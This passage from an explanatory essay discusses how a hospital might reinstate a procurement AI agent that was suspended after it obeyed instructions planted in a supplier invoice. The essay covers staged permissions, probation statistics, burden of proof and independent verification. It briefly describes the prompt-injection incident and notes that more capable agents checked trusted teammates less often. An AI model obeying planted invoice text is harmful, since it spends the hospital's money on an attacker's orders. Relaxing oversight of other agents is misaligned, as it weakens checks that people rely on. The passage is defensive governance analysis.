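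An agent that returns under its old identity has the opposite problem, because others may still rely on its earlier record. In the experiments on teams of AI agents, the more capable models checked a teammate much less often once it had a reliable record. A supplier's agent that behaves this way would check the hospital's agent least just after the hospital's agent returns, when checking matters most. The hospital should tell its suppliers that the agent is back on probation and mark the suspension in any registry they use.

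For an agent that obeyed a planted invoice, it is best to keep the old identity and issue a new credential, because its year of good orders is still evidence of how it works. If the hospital has replaced the underlying model, the old record describes a different system, so a new identity linked to the old one is more accurate.

### Returning permissions in stages

Whichever identity the agent has, it need not get all its permissions back at once. Saparning proposes that a certificate can approve a system "with conditions", such as extra logging, a human veto or an earlier reassessment. Other organisations' software could check these conditions, so a supplier would not have to phone the hospital before refusing an order that exceeds the agent's temporary limit.

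Suppose each day without the agent costs the hospital $15,000. Letting it reorder from established suppliers, with a cap of $20,000 a day, would recover $12,000 of that. If *p* is the probability that the agent is still compromised, this first step is worthwhile when

*p* × $20,000 < (1 − *p*) × $12,000,

which means when *p* is below 37.5 per cent. Restoring everything else, including payments to new accounts, would recover only another $3,000 a day, but it would let a compromised agent spend up to $600,000, or $580,000 more. That step is worthwhile only when *p* is below about 0.5 per cent (3,000/583,000). The hospital can give back most of the agent's work while it is still quite unsure, but it should be almost certain before it gives back the rest. It may prefer to keep a buyer's approval for new accounts permanently.

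Probation produces less evidence than people tend to assume. If the agent places 300 orders and none is bad, the hospital can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100 would be bad under the same conditions. After 30 clean orders, it could rule out only rates above about one in ten. In safety-critical settings, Saparning's scheme allows for this by requiring both the score and the lower end of its confidence interval to pass the threshold.

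An attacker can also wait for the probation to end, so a clean record is poor evidence that an attacker has gone, though it is good evidence that a random fault has. The hospital should also test the agent with invoices that contain planted instructions, including some unlike the one that fooled it.

### Who decides, and who has to prove the case

The burden of proof should depend on what the inquiry has found. In the first hours, when the hospital has only a suspicion, whoever wants to keep the agent suspended should have to justify the suspension. Once the inquiry has found the planted instructions, whoever wants the agent back should have to show that it no longer obeys them. Saparning's scheme is a useful model because it checks that all the required evidence is present before anyone scores it. If any evidence is missing, the system refuses approval or refers the case to a person.

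Operators must still be able to meet the burden of proof. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to bypasses, so a rule requiring proof of complete safety would keep every suspended model off permanently. The operator should have to show that it has dealt with the danger behind the suspension and that the agent is otherwise no riskier than similar agents in ordinary use. If the inquiry finds no cause, the capped first stage is a sensible compromise.

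The body that suspended an agent has a good claim to decide on its return because it knows the case best. But it is also judging its own earlier decision. A security team may be reluctant to restore an agent quickly, since that could look like admitting it overreacted, and the team will be blamed if the agent fails again. A company that suspended its own profitable model is biased toward restoring it. The return of Fable 5 raises the same concern about governments, since the Commerce Department issued the directive and CAISI, which tested the repair, is part of that department.

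A second decision-maker corrects these biases only if it doesn't share them. The head of procurement would be a poor choice at the hospital, because procurement wants its agent back. The security team could test the fix and the internal auditor could approve the return, each with a deadline so that neither can block the return by doing nothing. The security team alone could approve the capped first stage, because the delay costs $15,000 a day and a mistake at that stage costs at most $20,000 a day.

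Few outside bodies can yet do this for AI developers. Connecticut plans a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which the state may approve up to five independent organisations to verify that AI models meet risk standards. Participation is voluntary, and the verifiers can't compel access to the models of developers who don't take part. A regulator that orders a suspension could fill this gap by making such access a condition of lifting it.

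Sometimes nobody will apply to reinstate the agent, perhaps because the buyers have got used to ordering by hand. The hospital should then set a date, such as 90 days after the suspension, by which someone must either apply to reinstate it or permanently remove its identity and record why. Otherwise the agent remains the dormant threat that South warns about.
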